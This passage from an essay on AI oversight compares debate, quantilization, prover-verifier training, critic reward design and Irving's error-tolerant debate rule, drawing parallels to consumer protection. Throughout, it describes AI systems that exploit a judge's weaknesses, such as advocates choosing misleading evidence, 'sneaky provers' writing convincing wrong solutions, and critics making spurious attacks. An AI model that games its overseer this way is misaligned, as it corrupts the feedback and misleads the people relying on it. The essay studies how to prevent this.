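A critic that does not share the judge's bias can help correct it. Developers can also train the judge, limit how hard other systems optimise for its approval, or change the rules of the contest. In consumer policy, the rough counterparts are educating buyers, capping charges and requiring sellers to disclose prices.

However, the incentive to pay for these remedies is different. A bank loses revenue if it teaches customers to avoid overdraft fees, but a developer usually gains by correcting its own AI judge, because the judge's errors would otherwise end up in the developer's product. The exception is an error that users share, such as a taste for flattery, which may help sell the product.

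### Debate before a frozen judge and a trained one

An experiment published in August 2026 revisited the digits test of Irving and colleagues. It compared using debate to using a single advocate, then repeated the comparison with judges that had learned from the contest. The experiment used sets of pictures showing digits, clothes, or animals and vehicles. It also used an altered version of each set that removed the simplest statistical differences between classes.

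The researchers divided each picture into 36 cells, and the judge, a small neural network, saw only four of them. Without a critic, the advocate said what the picture showed and chose all four cells. In a debate, a critic chose two of the four and tried to lower the judge's confidence in the advocate's answer. Both players were search programs that calculated their best moves, so a poor result could not come from a player's failure to learn the game.

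The first judge was trained on randomly chosen cells and then frozen. The table shows how often the advocate's answer was right. In the first column, the advocate had no control over the cells and gave the answer that the judge favoured on average across all possible choices of cells. In the other two columns, every player chose the best cells available, and in the debate they took turns.

| Pictures | Random cells | Single advocate | Debate |
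|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, altered | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothes | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Clothes, altered | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Animals and vehicles | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Animals and vehicles, altered | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

With a single advocate, accuracy fell as the advocate optimised harder, because it found unusual combinations of cells that made the judge confident in a wrong answer. Debate's accuracy stayed fairly flat, but it never beat the random-cells column by more than 2.9 points when the two players were equally strong. The critic seems mainly to have kept the advocate from exploiting the judge's worst weaknesses, without otherwise making the judge much more accurate.

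The researchers then trained a separate judge for each version of the game, using the cells the players chose and the correct label for each picture. In the more realistic version, the judge could also see the advocate's answer. On the ordinary digits, the single advocate was right 94.4% of the time. Debates scored between 93.4% and 94.1% if each side chose two cells at once, and about 88% to 89% if the sides alternated. On the altered clothes, the only other set in this comparison, debate again at best matched the single advocate.

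These judges had learned mostly to believe the advocate but to mark it down when the cells contradicted its answer. That was enough to keep most answers honest without a critic. Debate could still help more when a judge can follow arguments, since these judges were small and saw only pixels. But the result suggests that some of a critic's benefit with a frozen judge comes from making up for the judge's lack of training.

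Training a judge resembles consumer education, but it relies on knowing the right answers, and developers most need debate on questions whose answers they don't know. They can train the judge on questions with known answers, as Anthropic (2023) did in its work on debate, and hope that what it learns carries over to harder ones. It makes sense for developers to pay for this training because they can reuse the judge.

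Replacing the judge may take fewer resources than training it. Elasky and colleagues propose an audit before developers rely on debate, to test whether the critic recognises errors better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. A judge that doesn't check those claims may need replacing even if the critic is good.

### Limiting how hard a system optimises

The image experiment varied the players' strength with a method called quantilization. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). The concern was that a system that maximises an imperfect measure of success may find solutions its operators never intended, such as making money on the stock market with a strategy that happens to crash it.

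A quantilizer starts from a set of actions that people have some reason to trust, such as those a human might take, each with its usual probability. It ranks them by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. No action can then become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was at the start, so

expected harm ≤ (expected harm of the original behaviour) / *q*.

Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's ordinary answers contains a trick that always fools the judge. A system that maximises the judge's score will use the trick every time. Even if nobody knows what the trick is, a system that picks at random from its top 10% of answers will use it at most 1% of the time, and one that picks from its top 1% at most 10% of the time.

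The drawback of quantilization is that good answers can be as rare as tricks. *When to use quantilization* concludes that the method works best when some fairly common actions are much better than average. Otherwise, imitating the original behaviour is usually best.

Both possibilities appeared in the image experiment. The single advocate's answers were most accurate, or nearly so, when it chose cells completely at random. But the judge's own accuracy first rose as the advocate learned to pick informative cells, then fell as the advocate began to exploit the judge. On five of the six sets of pictures, it peaked when the advocate was 78% to 95% of the way to full strength. Random choice did well here because a few random cells often give a fair impression of a picture, but a few random lines from a book would rarely answer a question about it.

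Quantilization resembles a cap on hidden charges, because it limits what a system can gain from the judge's errors without making the judge more accurate. The word limits in the DeepMind experiment were a cruder cap aimed at one known bias. But limiting optimisation also sacrifices some of a model's best answers, whereas a cap on bank fees removes only what the bank was taking from customers. A less cautious rival could release a stronger model, so developers have less reason to adopt this remedy than to improve the judge.

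Kenton and colleagues doubt that limiting optimisation or repeatedly updating the source of reward will keep working as well as debate when models become more capable. They reason that debate uses the stronger model's abilities to help the judge, so the help should improve with the model. The image experiment is only a limited test of this, because its players could show the judge parts of a picture but could not explain anything in words.

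### Training the judge alongside its opponents

In *prover–verifier training*, the judge learns from a rival's attempts to fool it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI applied the method to school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, wrote solutions in one of two roles. The helpful prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover earned them for incorrect solutions that convinced it.

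Training went in rounds. In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from the earlier provers, including the sneaky ones, and then trained the provers against it. The aim was a verifier with two properties:

- *Completeness*: it accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions.
- *Soundness*: it rejects every incorrect solution, however cleverly a prover has written it.

Neither property held perfectly, but the verifiers became harder to fool. The researchers attacked them with newly trained sneaky provers. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier trained with one hundredth as much computing power as the prover. Against a verifier trained with one thousandth as much, two of the three kinds of attack kept working until the fourth round.

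Training became unstable when the verifier was one ten-thousandth the size of the prover, perhaps because it was too weak to check the work. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes too easily. The researchers could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause of either result.

Prover–verifier training also helped people check solutions. When the researchers rewarded a prover only for correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable, and human checkers with 45 seconds per solution made more mistakes. After prover–verifier training, people could check the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, even though the prover had become much better at mathematics. They became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions, but that result comes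 from a pilot study with design flaws.

The helpful prover's solutions were easier to check, but it solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for a model trained only to be correct. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to remove the tax by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it. The translator must keep the solver's answer, even when it is wrong.

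In tests with smaller models, the solver was correct 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for ordinary prover–verifier training. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They note that the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score.

Prover–verifier training shows how competition can reduce a judge's errors instead of just working around them. The sneaky prover isn't rewarded for revealing how it fools the verifier, but the researchers label its solutions as wrong and train the next verifier on them. This correction depends on someone knowing the right answers, as it did with the trained image judges.

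A learned verifier also has no guarantee against new tricks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes methods that limit wrong acceptances for every possible strategy from those that limit only the average error on a set of tasks. It describes *Self-Proving Models* (2025), in which a fixed procedure written by people checks each answer, as an example of the stronger kind. Testing a learned verifier can show only that it has resisted the attacks someone has tried, and many questions have no fixed procedure that could replace it.

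Making a solution easier to check, like requiring sellers to show the full price, helps only if people can use the information. A developer will accept the loss of accuracy that comes with more checkable solutions, known as the legibility tax, if its customers need to check the model's work, but users who only want the right answer may choose a more accurate rival.

### Making false accusations costly

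Changing the critic's rewards may be easier than correcting the judge. In the MATH experiment, the critic made spurious attacks and had an advantage from speaking last. To curb both, the researchers have suggested penalizing the critic heavily if the proposer can identify a critique as spurious, and having both sides make closing statements at the same time.

Suppose a false accusation wins the critic 30% of the judge's votes on average, worth 0.3 points, and the critic loses a full point each time the proposer exposes one. False accusations then lose the critic points on average once the proposer exposes more than 30% of them. But without an answer key, the same judge who believed the accusation has to decide whether it was false. The proposer would also have a reason to call every critique spurious, and if the judge often agreed, the critic might stop raising real errors.

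Having both sides speak simultaneously requires no such decision. It would stop the critic from reversing its position after the proposer's last reply, though the critic could still exaggerate. Elasky and colleagues used simultaneous statements in each round, but their critic could agree with the proposer, so their results do not show how this would affect a critic that must attack. The MATH researchers are unsure whether such fixes would produce a robust game or whether subtler failures would keep appearing.

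Another approach lets the critic agree without losing. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal outline such a game in the discussion section of *When does debate help a weak judge?*. The two sides win or lose points when they disagree. When they agree, they score nothing if they are right, and both lose points if they are wrong.

This changes what a bluff is worth. In the DeepMind game, a bluff that fails costs the critic nothing. In the proposed game, if a win is worth one point and a loss costs one, a bluff that succeeds with probability *p* is worth

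*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.

Bluffing is then worthwhile only if it works more than half the time. The same arithmetic can discourage honest criticism. A critic that finds a real error but has only a 40% chance of convincing the judge may agree instead, unless the penalty for agreeing on a wrong answer is large and likely enough. That penalty, again, depends on someone discovering the error.

Elasky and colleagues plan to test this game in training. In an early test of a similar idea, Kenton and colleagues found that debates that could end in a draw did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse.

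Developers who have an answer key can reward useful criticism more directly. *ReCrit* (2026) sets the reward by comparing a model's first answer with its answer after criticism.

| First answer | Answer after criticism | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Large gain |
| Right | Right | Small gain |
| Right | Wrong | Large loss |
| Wrong | Wrong | Small loss |

The large penalty for spoiling a right answer addresses a problem that *Critique-RL* (2025) found in its early experiments. A critic rewarded for getting another model to correct its mistakes became more aggressive, and the model also became more likely to abandon correct answers as a result. These rewards depend on whether each answer was actually right, so a judge's verdict alone cannot supply them reliably.

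### Making the critic give its own answer

Attacking an answer is easier than defending one. If a critic had to offer its own answer, it could not win just by finding something to dislike in the other side's. Compulsory price disclosure works in a similar way, since a seller who criticises a rival's hidden fees must also show its own full price.

Attempts at this have often left the two sides with nothing to argue about. Elasky and colleagues abandoned debates between two proposers early on because neither had a reason to engage with the other if the judge assessed only the quality of their answers. The MATH researchers found that their two models often gave essentially the same solution and then either agreed or argued about trivial details.

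The image experiment shows why. In one version, the first player and the critic each named a class, and the first player's payoff was the judge's score for its own class minus the score for the critic's. If the first player's answer was strong, the critic did best by copying it. The payoff was then zero whichever cells the players revealed, so neither had a reason to choose informative ones. On the ordinary digits, the first player was right 93.8% of the time, but a judge that could not see the players' answers identified only 58.4% of the digits. A judge that saw four random cells did slightly better.

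Developers could require the two players to give different answers, but outside multiple-choice tests they can't reliably tell whether two long answers really differ. The researchers propose that the critic name its answer only after both players have revealed all their cells. The first player then has to prepare for any rival answer, and the critic has to find evidence for the answer it will name.

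With this rule, the judge identified 87.8% of the digits. That repaired the failure, but the judge had identified 92.3% with a critic that gave no answer of its own. When the judge could see the players' answers, all three rules worked about equally well. The rule therefore prevents one way debate can fail, but it doesn't make debate clearly better than ordinary criticism.

Developers have good reason to pay for experiments with rules like these. A 100-step training run in the MATH experiment cost about $250, though runs with the largest models would cost far more. A developer can also impose a new rule on both debaters at once, and neither can leave for a contest without that rule. By contrast, a ticket site that is the only one to disclose its fees may lose customers to its competitors.

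### Arguments that survive some wrong answers

Even with better training and rules, a judge may have errors that nobody has found. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, written for the UK's AI Security Institute, Irving (2025) proposes a way for a debate to allow for them. The proposal assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, but not that anyone knows which ones.

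A debate about a large question can break it down into many smaller ones, some of which a person answers. Under the proposed rule, the critic chooses in advance a set of questions on which it may overrule the person. Let *R*(*x*) = 1 if question *x* is in that set, and let μ describe how often each question comes up. The set must satisfy

Pr(*R*(*x*) = 1) ≤ ε for a question *x* drawn from μ.

Whenever the debate reaches one of these questions, the critic can replace the person's answer with any answer. If people err on no more than ε of the questions, the critic can correct every mistake. An argument that wins whatever the critic does must therefore also win when every answer is right, so it can't depend on people's errors.

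Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 0.2%, so the critic can overrule two answers. The table shows how some arguments for a true claim would fare, assuming people answer every question in them correctly.

| Argument | Answers the critic must overrule | Who wins |
|---|---|---|
| A chain of five steps, all necessary | 1 | Critic |
| Two separate proofs, each resting on one answer | 2 | Critic |
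| Three separate proofs, each resting on one answer | 3 | Honest debater |
| A majority of five answers | 3 | Honest debater |

The first two arguments lose even though the claim is true. Irving's rule gives up some correct conclusions to protect against errors nobody can locate. It also assumes that debaters have unlimited abilities, and Irving is unsure how well it would work if their abilities had realistic limits.

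#### Why the distribution of questions matters

The meaning of ε depends on whether it covers the questions people normally answer or those trained debaters ask. Irving points out that the two sets could be very different, because debaters may learn to concentrate on strange questions that people rarely see.

Suppose people answer 99.9% of ordinary questions correctly, and a debate relies on 400 unusual questions that together make up 0.05% of ordinary ones. People could get all 400 wrong and still be right on 99.9% of ordinary questions. If ε is 0.1% of ordinary questions, the critic can overrule all 400 answers, so an honest debater cannot win. If developers instead measure ε on the debaters' questions, and the 400 are equally common there, each makes up 0.25% of the total, more than ε allows, so the critic cannot overrule even one. But nobody knows whether people's error rate on such unusual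 questions is anywhere near as low as 0.1%.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives a reason to expect this problem. It argues that optimisation leaves AI systems' mistakes concentrated where human reviewers are least likely to notice them. It adds that AI systems' errors may be more correlated than people's. Three proofs that share a misunderstanding would give less protection than three independent ones.

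The rule is also hard to apply because the critic cannot write out its full list of questions. Irving suggests saving a copy of the critic before the debate and asking that copy whether it would overrule each answer, resetting it every time. Developers could test the copy on sample questions to check that it stays within its quota. But the copy would have to plan a great deal in advance, and Irving has no full solution to this.

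#### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography, asked Irving how anyone could choose ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can check, but many important questions have no known right answer to compare with people's answers.

Wei Dai also asked which kinds of question have arguments that survive an ε-fraction of errors, and offered a pessimistic analogy. In it, the human judge is replaced by an infallible source of answers about whether any given computer program will eventually stop running, and the debate is about one particular program. The critic could overrule every answer relevant to that program and still affect only a tiny fraction of all possible programs, so an honest debater could win only by proving the result without the source's help. Wei Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy was.

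Irving replied with two ways to choose ε. Where more time, people or expertise produce more accurate answers, researchers can use those answers to estimate how often ordinary answers are wrong. They also need to know μ, which is hard. Alternatively, developers can raise ε until the system stops making useful progress on its task and then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that the second option "isn't amazing". The reply did not address the analogy with computer programs.

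The second option sets ε by how many rejected correct answers developers can tolerate, not by how often people are wrong, so it may leave the system unprotected. A larger ε makes a system safer but causes it to reject more correct answers, so a developer in close competition gains by choosing a smaller one. The closest consumer counterpart is a safety margin in lending, such as a requirement that borrowers could still repay if interest rates rose. Lenders that compete for borrowers have a reason to relax such margins unless a regulator sets them. Public money has funded some research on this kind of protection, and Irving's post invited academics and nonprofits to apply for grants of up to £200,000.
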